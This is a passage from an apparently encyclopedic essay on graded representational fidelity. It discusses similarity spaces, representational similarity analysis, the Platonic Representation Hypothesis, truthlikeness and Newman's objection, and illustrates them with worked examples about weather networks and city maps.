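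They imagine someone whose concept of a rock has values on only three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. A second person's concept has the same three values, but her space also has a dimension for how animate things are, and she thinks rocks are much more animate than turtles. Her space contains all of the first person's, yet it seems wrong to say the two have similar concepts of a rock.

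This example is less of a problem for comparing distances than for comparing positions. If the second person thinks rocks are so animate, her point for rocks lies farther from her point for bricks than it otherwise would. Her distances will therefore correlate less well with the first person's, and the investigator can measure how much the two disagree without first deciding whether they have "the same" space.

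Fodor and Lepore are right, though, that matching distances alone don't give the points any content. Laakso and Cottrell could pair the points of two networks only because they knew which colour sample had caused each one. Churchland can accept this, but he still has to explain how much of a point's content comes from its causes and how much from its distances to other points.

### Representational similarity analysis

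The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman had described this kind of match in 1970 and called it a *second-order isomorphism*. They asked people to judge how similar pairs of American states were in shape, once from outlines and once from the names alone, and the two sets of judgements agreed closely. Like the second-order resemblance in Churchland's account, a second-order isomorphism requires only that the memories of two states resemble each other when the states' shapes do, so a memory of Colorado doesn't have to be rectangular.

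Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, brought the idea into neuroscience to solve a practical problem. A brain scanner measures activity in small blocks of tissue, and a computer model consists of artificial units, so there is no obvious way to pair the parts of one with the parts of the other. Their method avoids the pairing in four steps:

1. Choose a list of items, such as photographs, and present them to both systems.
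2. Record the pattern of activity that each item produces in each system.
3. Within each system, compute the distance between the patterns for every pair of items.
4. Correlate the two lists of distances.

Researchers usually arrange the distances in a square table called a *representational dissimilarity matrix*. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) explain in *The topology and geometry of neural representations* that this table leaves out the roles of individual neurons and shows how easy it is to tell the items apart.

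Suppose two small networks each receive weather data for four days. Network A has two middle units, whose activities are (1, 1) on Monday, (2, 1) on Tuesday, (4, 2) on Wednesday and (6, 2) on Thursday. Network B has three, with activities (6, 1, 0), (6, 3, 0), (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1). Four days make six pairs:

| Pair of days | Distance in A | Distance in B | Difference in air pressure (hPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
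| Monday, Tuesday | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Monday, Wednesday | 3.2 | 3.6 | 30 |
| Monday, Thursday | 5.1 | 4.6 | 50 |
| Tuesday, Wednesday | 2.2 | 4.1 | 20 |
| Tuesday, Thursday | 4.1 | 4.1 | 40 |
| Wednesday, Thursday | 2.0 | 2.4 | 20 |

The distances in A and B have a correlation of 0.85. The biggest difference is for Tuesday and Wednesday, which are fairly close in A but far apart in B.

The last column lists the differences in actual air pressure between the four days, which had pressures of 980, 990, 1010 and 1030 hectopascals. Its correlation with A's distances is above 0.99, and with B's it is 0.82, so A's inner space fits the differences in pressure better. The correlation is a graded measure of fidelity, but only for the relation the investigator chose. If the networks' target were temperature, she would need a different column, and B might fit it better.

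Laakso and Cottrell's second experiment includes a comparison of this kind, since the real code consists of measurements of the samples. The networks' distances had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another but only 0.23 with the distances among the measurements. The networks therefore captured the physical similarity of the samples rather poorly, though distances among raw measurements were the wrong standard if the target was the five colour categories.

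### Do networks converge on the same distances?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks are becoming more alike because they are all approaching the same model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of things outside. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and a network that learns from enough of them might recover what produced them. The researchers suggest that networks converge because each task a network must do rules out some ways of representing the data, and because larger networks are more likely to reach the best of those that remain.

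Their main measure uses only each item's nearest neighbours. For each item, they find the *k* closest items in each network and compute the share that appears in both sets, then average the shares across all items. In the weather example with *k* = 1, each day has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the score is a perfect 1, although the full lists of distances have a correlation of only 0.85.

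Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models using photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks tended to have similar neighbourhoods, while weaker models varied more. The researchers then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, treating each image and its caption as one item. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods agreed with those of the vision models.

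This goes further than Laakso and Cottrell's result, because pixels and words are much less alike than different codes for the same readings. But people write captions to fit images, so the two kinds of data are linked by their human source as well as by the world they describe. Huh and colleagues also accept that differences between senses may limit convergence. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

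Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the size of the networks inflates many similarity scores. One cause is the number of units in a layer. On several popular measures, two unrelated networks score above zero, and this chance score grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of units and *n* the number of items. For shared neighbours, the chance score is *k*/(*n* − 1), where *k* is the number of neighbours compared for each item, so it doesn't depend on the number of units.

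The other cause is the number of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 144, so deeper networks can look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

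To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items in one network many times, so that Monday in A might go with Thursday in B, and recompute the score each time to learn what scores arise by chance. When a study reports the best match among layers, they also take the best match after each shuffle. A real score counts as zero if it falls below a threshold set by the shuffled scores, and a perfect score stays at 1. With only four items, as in the weather example, even a high correlation is weak evidence. There are 24 ways to pair the days, and the true pairing gives a correlation of 0.85, but so does the pairing that swaps Monday and Tuesday in B.

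After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Vision and language models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that networks converge on "who is near whom". The result undermines Huh and colleagues' broader claim that models measure distances more similarly as they get larger, but it supports the trend they found with their main measure.

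Other researchers have extended the hypothesis to brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a test from it. If larger and more capable models come closer to a true picture of reality, and brains share that picture, then such models should also match brain activity better. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) examines a stronger version, which holds that the geometry of two spaces is enough to translate one into the other without knowing in advance which points correspond. Its method searches brain data directly for a space that different people share. If such translation worked in general, distances could partly replace the labelled colour samples that Laakso and Cottrell needed.

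*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that agreement among networks doesn't show that they represent reality. Some of the agreement may come from chance correlations, which researchers could mistake for representation if they have no account of what determines a state's content. The paper recommends studying how systems use their inner states in tasks. Its objection resembles Fodor and Lepore's complaint that Churchland had measured similarity between brain states and called it similarity of meaning.

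### The limits of comparing distances

Suppose a researcher compares two systems using photographs of animals on grass and cars on roads. One system responds to the shapes of the objects and ignores colour, while the other responds only to whether the picture is mostly green or mostly grey. Both put the animals in one group and the cars in another, so the distances between pictures in one system correlate strongly with those in the other, even though the systems respond to different features. A photograph of a cow on a road would reveal the difference, but the researcher would have to think of including one. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that such comparisons can lead researchers to mistaken conclusions about mechanism, which could explain why studies of primate vision and deep networks have produced contradictory findings.

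The result also depends on how the researcher measures distance. Suppose three photographs produce the patterns (1, 1), (5, 5) and (5, 3). In a straight line, the second point is closer to the third, at a distance of 2, than to the first, at about 5.7. But if distance is the angle between the patterns, measured from (0, 0), the second is closer to the first, because both lie in the same direction. The angle doesn't depend on the overall strength of the activity. Leaving strength out makes sense if it reflects only the brightness of the photograph, but loses information if the system uses it for something else. Gröger and colleagues note that the choice of measure can change which models appear to match the brain best.

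Researchers can choose from many measures, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature "hopelessly replete with competing methods". Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that comparing pairs of distances can miss the overall shape of a space. For example, a ring of hues and a ring with a small gap have nearly the same distances, but a path can go all the way around only the unbroken ring.

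A high average can also hide an important difference. There are 4,950 distances among 100 items, and each item is involved in only 99 of them, or 2 per cent. Two systems could therefore disagree completely about one item and still have a very high correlation. Fodor and Lepore point out that a landscape with a tiger in it may be quite similar to the same landscape without one, so an animal that confused the two would probably die early even though it scored very well on this measure.

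Two systems can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Two cartographers who rely on the same faulty survey will draw maps with the same mistakes. Networks that learn from the same photographs or human writing may agree for a similar reason. Comparing a network with measurements of the world avoids this problem, but the investigator has to know which measurements describe its target.

Such a comparison still doesn't show whether the network has captured causal structure. On the four days in the example, a good barometer would read 980, 990, 1010 and 1030, the same as the air pressure. The table's last column would be identical if it listed differences in the readings, so A's distances fit both equally well. But the pressure causes the reading, not the reverse, and distances can't show this because the distance between two days is the same in either direction.

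The hypothesis of Huh and colleagues has a similar gap. They define a representation of reality as a representation of the *joint distribution* over events, which specifies how likely each combination of events is. As with the barometer and the storms, these probabilities don't determine what an intervention would do. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) comes closer to causal questions by studying networks that predict how a situation will change after an action. It examines whether training them to make consistent predictions also makes their inner spaces more alike. But its primary measure is again shared neighbours. Two networks could have the same neighbours, and even the same distances, for every day on record while only one predicts that pushing the needle down would bring a storm.

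## How correspondence can come in degrees

In the weather example, both networks matched the differences in air pressure to some degree, and network A matched them better. But a single score doesn't show how two representations differ. One might cover fewer relations than the other, draw coarser distinctions or contain more mistakes, and a representation that is better in one of these ways can be worse in another. Some philosophers deny that content comes in degrees at all. They hold that a thought is either true of something or not, so talk of degrees is at best a way of counting truths.

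### Relations, fineness and accuracy

A map that shows only roads preserves distances and directions. With contour lines added, it also preserves differences in height, so it matches the land in one more respect. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, adopts a definition that requires only some parts of a representation to correspond to parts of its target, and only some of the relations among them to match, so a sketchy inner map still counts as a map.

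A map can also show a single relation in finer or coarser detail. A sea chart with a different shade of blue for each hundred metres of depth would distinguish spots that look the same on the chart with only five shades. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, calls the smallest difference that a representation can show its *resolution*. He imagines a thermometer that covers 0 to 100 °C, with a column that moves only in one-degree steps. The column has only 101 possible heights, so the temperature can rise by half a degree without moving it.

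Resolution is different from accuracy. A watch that shows tenths of a second but runs five minutes fast has finer resolution than a clock with only an hour hand, but the clock may be correct.

Defenders of the *gradual-features hypothesis* hold that the features of structural representations come in degrees, and that animals do better if their brains can adjust those features. They treat the number of relations and the fineness of distinctions as two dimensions of similarity, and they distinguish detail from accuracy. Suppose a man knows only that his friend likes tea, but predicts that she will order green jasmine tea in a café. If she orders black tea with vanilla, his prediction was detailed but wrong. A less detailed prediction, that she would order tea, would have been right.

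The two dimensions of similarity are separate only if "relation" means a kind of relation, such as distance or height. If it means an individual comparison, such as "this spot is deeper than that one", then each shade of blue added to a depth chart lets the chart preserve more relations.

A more detailed representation is not always more useful. When a driver is parking, a warning sound that rises in pitch as the gap shrinks helps her use the space well, but on a motorway it may confuse her, and a single alarm may work better. There is little evidence that brains adjust detail in this way, as defenders of the hypothesis acknowledge. Their main suggestion comes from research on psychedelic drugs. By overstimulating one type of serotonin receptor, these drugs may make the brain's predictions so detailed that sensory input keeps conflicting with them, and objects then seem to change shape.

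### Three maps of five cities

The same philosophers illustrate fineness with two maps of five cities that use darker shades for larger cities. Adding a third map shows why detail and accuracy can be hard to combine into one score.

Suppose the cities, from largest to smallest, are A, B, D, C and E. A map ranks a pair of cities if it gives them different shades, and leaves the pair unranked if it gives them the same shade. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* cities, so five cities make ten pairs. A group of *g* cities with the same shade leaves *g*(*g* − 1)/2 pairs unranked. Map x has one group of three cities and one of two, so it leaves 3 + 1 = 4 pairs unranked and ranks the other six.

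| Map | Shades, from darkest to lightest | Pairs ranked | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | A, B, D / C, E | 6 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| y | A, B / D / C, E | 8 | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| z | A, B / E / C, D | 8 | 6 | 2 | 75% |

Map y is better than x because it correctly ranks every pair that x does and two more, A over D and B over D. It is also better than z, which ranks as many pairs but wrongly puts E above both C and D. Maps x and z are harder to compare. Each gets six pairs right, but x leaves the other four unranked, while z leaves two unranked and gets two wrong.

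To decide between x and z, we need to know how bad an error is compared with an omission. Let each error cost *w* and each unranked pair cost *u*:

score = correct − *w* × wrong − *u* × unranked.

Map x then scores 6 − 4*u*, map y scores 8 − 2*u*, and map z scores 6 − 2*w* − 2*u*. Map y scores highest as long as neither penalty is negative. Map x scores higher than z if the penalty for errors, *w*, is larger than the penalty for omissions, *u*, and lower if it is smaller.

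Sometimes a map's purpose determines how much its errors and omissions matter. Suppose a traveller has to pick the larger city in each of the ten pairs and tosses a coin whenever her map doesn't rank them. She can expect to be right eight times with x, nine with y and seven with z, so she should prefer x to z. But an animal that froze whenever its inner map ranked two hiding places equally might be harmed more by omissions than by errors, so a map like z could serve it better.

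Using a standard formula still involves this choice. The simplest version of Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between rankings, subtracts the number of errors from the number of correct pairs and divides by the total number of pairs. This is equivalent to setting *w* to 1 and *u* to 0, and it gives 0.6 for x, 0.8 for y and 0.4 for z. Since y is clearly better than the others, fidelity can come in degrees even if some pairs of maps have no fixed order.

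### Similarity and success

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, treat similarity as a variable that ranges from no match to a complete match, in order to explain why some systems perform a task better than others. They propose that interventions that make an inner structure more similar to its target will usually make the system more successful, and that interventions that reduce the similarity will make the system less successful.

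Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain containing *place cells*, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. The tendency of different cells to be active together corresponds to the distances between their places. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine putting a rat in a maze it has already learned and distorting this pattern of joint activity. If the rat relies on the match between the pattern and the maze, it should become worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion. Because the experiment is imagined, this prediction clarifies their claim but doesn't confirm it.

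Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the rat's brain pattern alone does not explain its success, even though the experimenter would change only the brain. The pattern determines what the rat does, but whether the rat succeeds depends on how the pattern and the maze fit together. If someone rebuilt the maze to fit the distorted pattern, the rat would take a different path and still find the food.

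They also accept that more similarity helps only up to a point. Beyond that point, it could reduce success, because a more complex map takes more time and energy to build and use, and a statistical model that follows every quirk of past data tends to predict new cases worse.

Their proposal is easiest to apply when one map is better than another however we weigh errors and omissions. For example, swapping the shades of D and E on map z turns it into map y, which is clearly better. Changing z to x removes two errors but adds two omissions, so whether it raises or lowers similarity depends on how we weigh them. We may weigh them differently for different tasks, in which case the same change could raise similarity for one task and lower it for another.

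### The case for all-or-nothing content

Each comparison on the city maps is either right or wrong. E is smaller than C, so a map that shows E as larger is wrong about that pair. An accuracy of 75 per cent means that six comparisons are true and two are false. On this view, each content is either true or false, and only collections of contents have degrees of accuracy.

Pollon (2007), in *The Measure Of Meaning*, opposes this way of thinking about concepts and traces it to Dretske and Fodor, who thought contents themselves can't come in degrees. Dretske argued in 1981 that a signal carries the information that it is raining either completely or not at all. If some of the information is missing, the receiver doesn't learn even in part that it is raining.

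Fodor argued in 1987 that confidence comes in degrees but that what a person is confident *of* doesn't. Someone may be nearly certain, or quite doubtful, that Callas was a better singer than Tebaldi, but either that is the belief in question or it isn't. Fodor added that we could understand "more or less believing" something only if we already understood believing it outright, in which case we wouldn't need the degrees.

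In 1998 Fodor gave another argument, this time against the view that two thinkers' concepts are similar but not identical. Suppose two people have similar concepts of George Washington because both believe he was the first president, although only one believes he wore wooden dentures. This explanation works only if they share the belief about the presidency, including the concept of a president. If those were only similar too, that similarity would also need explaining. Fodor concluded that similar content presupposes identical content. He also thought that psychology needs shared contents, because the generalisation that people who believe it is raining take umbrellas covers many people only if they all believe the same thing.

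Reasoning seems to need exact content as well. Suppose a planner thinks that if E is larger than C, the new hospital should go to E. She then looks at map z, sees that E is larger than C, and concludes that the hospital should go to E. Her conclusion follows only if "E is larger than C" means the same thing both times. Similar meanings wouldn't be enough, because small differences can add up over many steps, and someone could end up reasoning about a different subject.

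### Exact content, graded accuracy

These arguments make a good case that content has to be definite, but a representation with definite content can still fit its target to a greater or lesser degree, as Cummins's distinction between content and target shows. Map z always shows E as larger than C, but its accuracy depends on which cities the planner applies it to. If she used the same pattern of shades for five other cities, it might rank all eight pairs correctly. Its accuracy would then rise from 75 to 100 per cent with no change in content, because the target had changed.

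Gładziejewski illustrates the distinction with an example from Cummins. As a car moves forward, a rudder inside it follows an S-shaped groove and turns the steering wheel, which takes the car safely through an S-shaped track. With a groove of another shape, the car crashes. Gładziejewski identifies the content of a groove with the track it would successfully guide the car through, and distinguishes this from the track the car is actually on. The two tracks can differ a lot or a little. If the groove turned a few centimetres too late, the car might only scrape a wall.

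Fodor's argument about similarity has a related weakness. Laakso and Cottrell matched points across their networks by colour sample rather than by shared content, so two networks can have a similarity of 0.9 even if no state in one has exactly the same content as any state in the other.

Fodor could reply that psychologists still need to know when two people have the same belief. Pollon suggests that a sentence such as "It is raining" may label a group of similar mental states instead of a single content that everyone shares. He compares concepts to measurements. Two people who measure the same rod might get 99.8 and 100.1 centimetres, and both have still measured its length. Similarity may be enough for generalisations about umbrellas, which allow exceptions anyway. One person's reasoning still needs exact content, but a person can secure this by using the same inner state in each step.

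Pollon's main argument for graded content concerns error. If a state meant whatever causes it, then when a cat in the fog triggered someone's *dog* state, the state would mean *dog or cat*, and the person would have made no mistake. To avoid this, he uses Chris Eliasmith's theory, which measures how strongly each inner state depends statistically on each kind of thing. Across all conditions, the *dog* state depends most strongly on dogs, so it means *dog*. On one foggy evening it may depend most strongly on a cat, in which case the person misrepresents the cat as a dog.

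This solution uses degrees of dependence to determine content, and it allows one person's *dog* state to follow dogs more reliably than another's. But the content could still be all-or-nothing. If the state means *dog* and the animal is a cat, the person is simply wrong. The solution works mainly because it separates what the state means from what causes it on a given occasion, as Cummins's distinction does.

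### When errors have a size

Counting true statements works less well for quantities that vary continuously. Suppose city E has 200,000 people. One atlas gives its population as 210,000 and another as 600,000. Both figures are false, but the first is off by 10,000 and the second by 400,000.

The score for map z has the same problem. It is six pairs out of eight whether the map's two errors are small or large. If D, C and E have 220,000, 210,000 and 200,000 people, the errors hardly matter. If they have 700,000, 400,000 and 50,000, the map places a small city above two much larger ones.

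A defender of the all-or-nothing view can answer by dividing each figure into yes-or-no questions. Does E have at least 1,000 people? At least 2,000? At least 3,000? Someone who relies on the first atlas will answer ten of these questions wrongly, from 201,000 to 210,000. Someone who relies on the second will answer 400 wrongly. More generally, if *a* is the figure in the atlas, *b* the true population, *h* the step from one question to the next and *N* the number of wrong answers, then

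*h* × *N* → |*a* − *b*| as *h* → 0.

The size of an error therefore reappears as a count of wrong answers. No single answer has to be half true.

This makes it hard to see graded fidelity as a rival to truth. Graded fidelity summarises how many claims are true and how far the false ones are from the truth. But the summary also depends on which questions someone chooses. If the figures in the questions rise in equal steps, the second atlas's error is 40 times as large as the first's. If each figure is instead the previous one multiplied by the same small factor, so that going from 1,000 to 2,000 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000, the error is only about 23 times as large. The measure also depends on which relations one compares.

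A summary of either/or facts can still explain things. Each person counted in an unemployment rate either has a job or doesn't, but a rise in the rate can explain why shops in a town are closing. Similarly, the overall fit between a rat's inner map and its maze could explain how quickly the rat finds food, even if each detail of the map were either right or wrong.

### Is a detector a very coarse map?

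If even a very low degree of similarity counts, the simplest devices may have some. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes and switches the furnace on or off. Philosophers usually regard the strip as at most a *detector*, something that responds reliably to some condition. Maps are supposed to be different because they share a structure with what they represent.

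Morgan (2014), in *Representations gone mental*, denies that detectors and structural representations work in different ways. The thermostat's strip also has a structure, since its possible shapes correspond to possible temperatures. Its shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 34 °C than to its shape at 17 °C. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, agree that the difference is one of degree. Other philosophers had claimed that structural representations better explain how content can affect behaviour and why a state has one content and not another. Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that detectors explain both equally well, or equally badly.

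Counting comparisons illustrates the view that correspondence comes in degrees. A device with *k* ordered states can match *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons between conditions in the world. A car's warning system with a single alarm has two states, on and off, so it can match only one comparison. If the system has ten pitches, one for each range of distances, it can match 45. A designer could keep adding pitches, and no single addition would turn the detector into a map.

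Representations can also differ in how many dimensions they preserve. Maley describes a thermometer as a structural representation with one dimension, because the height of its liquid rises and falls with the temperature. In a black-and-white photograph, positions on the paper preserve positions in the scene, and the shade at each point preserves the brightness there. Maley explains what makes a representation structural but leaves open what makes something a representation at all.

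Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think a thermostat's strip differs in kind from a map. They imagine altering the strip so that its shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C. The thermostat would work as well as before, as long as 33 °C still produced its own shape and that shape still put the furnace in the right setting, so the original similarity between the strip's shapes and the temperatures wasn't necessary. A map whose places were rearranged in this way would stop being useful.

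This is convincing for a device that has a separate rule for each shape. An ordinary thermostat uses a single contact for every temperature. Its strip touches the contact when the room is cold and bends away as the room warms up. If the altered strip had nearly the same shape at 33 °C as at 17 °C, it could touch the contact and heat a room that was already too hot. The order of the shapes therefore matters in this device, though the exact distances between them may not. Whether a detector relies on structure seems to depend on how the rest of the device uses the detector's states, which can differ between devices with the same number of states.

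They also argue that detectors and maps control behaviour differently. For example, two people may be walking to the same address. One knows the route and just reacts to landmarks, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other has never been there and follows a satellite navigation system. The surroundings guide the first walker at every step, while the second walker's behaviour also depends on the map stored in the system. A map can be useful even when its target is absent, such as when someone plans next month's trip.

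This is a better reason to distinguish detectors from maps, because adding states to a detector wouldn't let anyone plan with it. But it doesn't give a sharp boundary either. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski say that a system needs detectors to correct its inner map, as a navigation system needs a receiver to find its position. They also describe a continuum of structural representations, which vary in how complex their relations are, what the system can do with them and how independent they are of the surroundings.

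Even if detectors and maps are of the same kind, it is unclear what that kind is. Morgan finds structural representations even in plants. He concludes that these may be genuine representations but aren't distinctively mental, so explaining imagination or planning requires something more. Facchin argued in 2021 that detectors merely pass on the effects of their causes, and that structural representations therefore do no more. Maley notes that Facchin has since disavowed those claims because he had conflated different types of structural representation.

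### How far a state is a representation at all

In 1994, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio proposed that being a representation is a matter of degree. Their continuum runs from processes that respond almost directly to the surroundings to processes that depend entirely on inner states. A process's place on the continuum depends on how much computation the system needs to turn sensory input into something it can use. Defenders of the gradual-features hypothesis take the more modest view that a representation can be more or less independent of current sensory input without being more or less of a representation.

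Gładziejewski distinguishes two levels of independence. Neither the groove in the self-driving car nor the steering wheel it guides has causal contact with the track. But the groove is useful only while the car as a whole is on the track, so Gładziejewski calls it *weakly decouplable*. He then imagines a car that also contains a small model of itself and a set of miniature tracks, on which it can test different grooves before it sets off. This inner model is *strongly decouplable*, because the car can use it when the real track is absent.

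Parts of the brain seem to depend on current sensory input to different degrees. The retina depends mostly on incoming light, though it also filters the signal. The primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing, depends partly on signals from elsewhere in the brain. In one experiment, researchers could read information about an object's rotation from activity there, although the images on the screen contained none. A network of areas that is active during daydreaming and planning depends much less on current input.

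None of these differences determines how faithful a representation is. The groove can fit its track perfectly even though the car can't use the groove until the car starts to move. While a rat is resting, its place cells can fire in sequences that correspond to possible routes, and the rat may use these sequences to plan. But if the rat has learned the maze badly, the routes will lead to dead ends.

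## Whether the degree depends on arbitrary choices

Each score in the weather and city examples depended on which relations an investigator chose to compare, such as distances or rankings by size, and on how they chose to count mistakes. If equally good choices gave the opposite result, then which of two maps fits its target better would not be a fact about the world. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman and the philosophers Nelson Goodman and David Miller each gave an argument that points to this conclusion.

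### A perfect match for any four states

In 1928, Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's claim that perception gives us knowledge only of the world's structure. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, reports Newman's argument that anyone can arrange a set of objects to have any structure, as long as the set has the right number of members. If so, knowing the world's structure amounts to knowing how many things it contains.

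This is easy to prove for four states. Let the target be four variables: air pressure (*P*), a barometer's reading (*B*), a storm (*S*) and a flood (*F*). Pressure directly affects the reading and the storm, and the storm directly affects the flood. Take any four inner states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, perhaps from a network that has never received weather data.

1. Pair *a* with *P*, *b* with *B*, *c* with *S* and *d* with *F*.
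2. Define a relation *R* that holds from *a* to *b*, from *a* to *c* and from *c* to *d*, and between no other states.
3. Check all 16 ordered pairs of states. *R* holds for three of them, and these correspond to the three direct effects. It fails for the other 13, which correspond to pairs of variables with no direct effect. The match is perfect.

The proof uses nothing about the states except that there are four of them. In mathematics, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so four states have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations among them, including one for every possible pattern of arrows. The same states therefore also match a false graph in which the barometer causes the storm. In general, if *f* pairs states with worldly items one-to-one and *T* is any relation among the items, we can define

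*R(x, y)* holds if and only if *T(f(x), f(y))* holds.

If fidelity were the best match that any relation between a system and a target could achieve, every large enough system would match every target perfectly, because the relation could leave out any extra states. Fidelity would then have no degrees.

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about processes. A stone warming in the sun passes through a continuous series of states. Someone could divide this series into intervals and label them as the steps of any simple computer program, and the stone would then seem to be running that program.

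### Similar in what respect?

Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) gives the example of luggage at an airport. A bystander may notice the bags' colour and shape, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Two bags may be very similar to the pilot and completely different to the passengers. Goodman concluded that we say almost nothing when we call two things similar unless we specify in what respects.

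We can't avoid choosing which respects matter by counting all of them. Suppose the world contained only four things, and every set of them counted as a property shared by its members. Two of the things, *a* and *b*, would then share four properties: the set of just those two, the two sets that add one other thing, and the set of all four. Any other two things would also share four. With *n* things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so by this count a red suitcase shares as many properties with a cloud as with another red suitcase.

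Newman's relation *R* was a list made up to fit the target. Goodman's problem remains even if we exclude such lists, because weight and colour are both ordinary properties. An investigator who compares inner states by straight-line distance and another who compares them by angle are like the pilot and the bystander.

### Counting errors in another vocabulary

Paul Churchland's optimism about science requires that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Philosophers call this closeness *truthlikeness*. Miller showed in the 1970s that if we measure truthlikeness by counting a theory's errors, the result depends on the vocabulary used to state the theory.

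Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A describes it as cold, rainy and windy, and theory B as cold, dry and still. A has one error and B has three. Now suppose we describe the weather with the terms "hot", "hot if and only if rainy" and "hot if and only if windy". A day is "hot if and only if rainy" when it is both hot and rainy, or neither.

| | Truth | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|---|
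| Hot | yes | no | no |
| Rainy | yes | yes | no |
| Windy | yes | yes | no |
| Hot if and only if rainy | yes | no | yes |
| Hot if and only if windy | yes | no | yes |

In the new vocabulary, A is wrong on all three points and B is wrong only about the heat. Neither theory has changed, because each vocabulary can express everything the other can.

We defined the new terms from the old ones, but the old ones can also be defined from the new, so this doesn't show that the new terms are artificial. For example, a language could have the simple word "blent" for days that are hot if and only if they are rainy. Its speakers could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if blent", and they might think that our word was the artificial one.

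Some comparisons don't depend on the vocabulary. In the five-city example, both maps are accurate and everything map x shows follows from map y, so y gives more of the truth in any language. Miller's argument applies to cases such as A and B, where both representations contain errors and neither follows from the other.

### Are some relations more natural?

One reply to Newman is that only some relations are real features of the world. Isaac reports that the philosopher David Lewis answered a related argument of Putnam's this way, by considering only *natural* relations. Russell had tried something similar in a letter to Newman, where he admitted the force of the objection and suggested a relation that he thought people could both perceive directly and find in the world.

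This reply works against Newman because his relation *R* is just a list of pairs that need have nothing else in common. If we allow only relations such as "is more active than" or "fires just before", four states may well fail to match the graph, so a match would be informative.

It is less successful against Miller, because two vocabularies can be equally natural. "Hot" and "blent" seem not to be, since hot days share a physical condition, whereas a hot, wet day and a cold, dry one seem to have little in common except that both are blent. But suppose two balls of equal mass are rolling along a track at 10 metres per second. One forecast gives their speeds as 13 and 13, and another as 12 and 8. The total error is 6 for the first forecast and 4 for the second, so the second is better. Physicists also describe such a pair by the speed of its midpoint and the difference between the two speeds,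 which are really 10 and 0. The first forecast implies 13 and 0, for a total error of 3, and the second implies 10 and 4, for a total error of 4, so the first is better under this description.

The reply doesn't help with Goodman's problem, since a bag's weight and colour are both natural properties. The place cells in a rat's hippocampus raise the same difficulty. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, notes that neighbouring cells are no more likely to represent nearby places than randomly chosen ones. Distance in the tissue and joint activity are both natural relations among the cells, but only joint activity matches the layout of the maze.

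### Relations we make up and relations we find

Isaac thinks that Newman and Putnam confuse two levels of talk about isomorphism. On the mathematical level, an investigator compares two models, such as two lists of distances, and can prove exactly how well they match. On the conceptual level, she claims more loosely that certain relations in a brain or a map mirror certain relations in its target, and that something explains this, such as a mechanism that connects the two. On Isaac's view, Putnam invents a model of the stone and then treats the model's invented features as features of the stone.

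Isaac compares the whole numbers with the positive fractions. There is another fraction between any two fractions, but no whole number between 2 and 3, so the two orders don't match. Someone could rearrange the fractions, as 1, ½, 2, ⅓, 3 and so on, to match the order of the whole numbers. But this wouldn't convince anyone that the original orders matched, because the question was about order of size.

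Scientists also have to find relations that are already there. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in a cat's visual cortex in the 1950s, they assumed that the cells' activity mirrored something in the scene, but they didn't know what. They tried spots of light and dark without success. Then one of them pushed a slide too far into the projector, which moved a line across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. The cells responded to moving edges at particular angles. Hubel and Wiesel had to find a feature of the scene that affected the cells through the cat's eyes, and couldn't simply define one that matched the cells' activity.

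This is a good answer to Newman and Putnam, and it doesn't require any relation to have a special metaphysical status. But Isaac concedes much of what Goodman wanted. He accepts that investigators choose their models and that many models fit the same data, although scientific method and available mathematics limit the choice. Other reasonable models of the two weather networks could therefore give a correlation other than 0.85. Isaac also doesn't settle whether to count errors about rain or about blent days. He does add that, for brains, physiology, ecology and evolution also limit the choice, which suggests looking at how the system itself uses its states.

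### Relations that a system uses

The philosopher Nicholas Shea counts a match only if its structure is *exploitable*. The system's later processing must be sensitive to the relation among its inner states, and the matching relation in the world must matter to what the system does.

In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin recounts one of Shea's examples. Suppose vervet monkeys have a different alarm call for each of three predators, and the taller the predator, the higher the pitch of its call. The calls then match the predators' heights perfectly. But the monkeys respond to each call separately and ignore which of two calls is higher, so they don't use this match.

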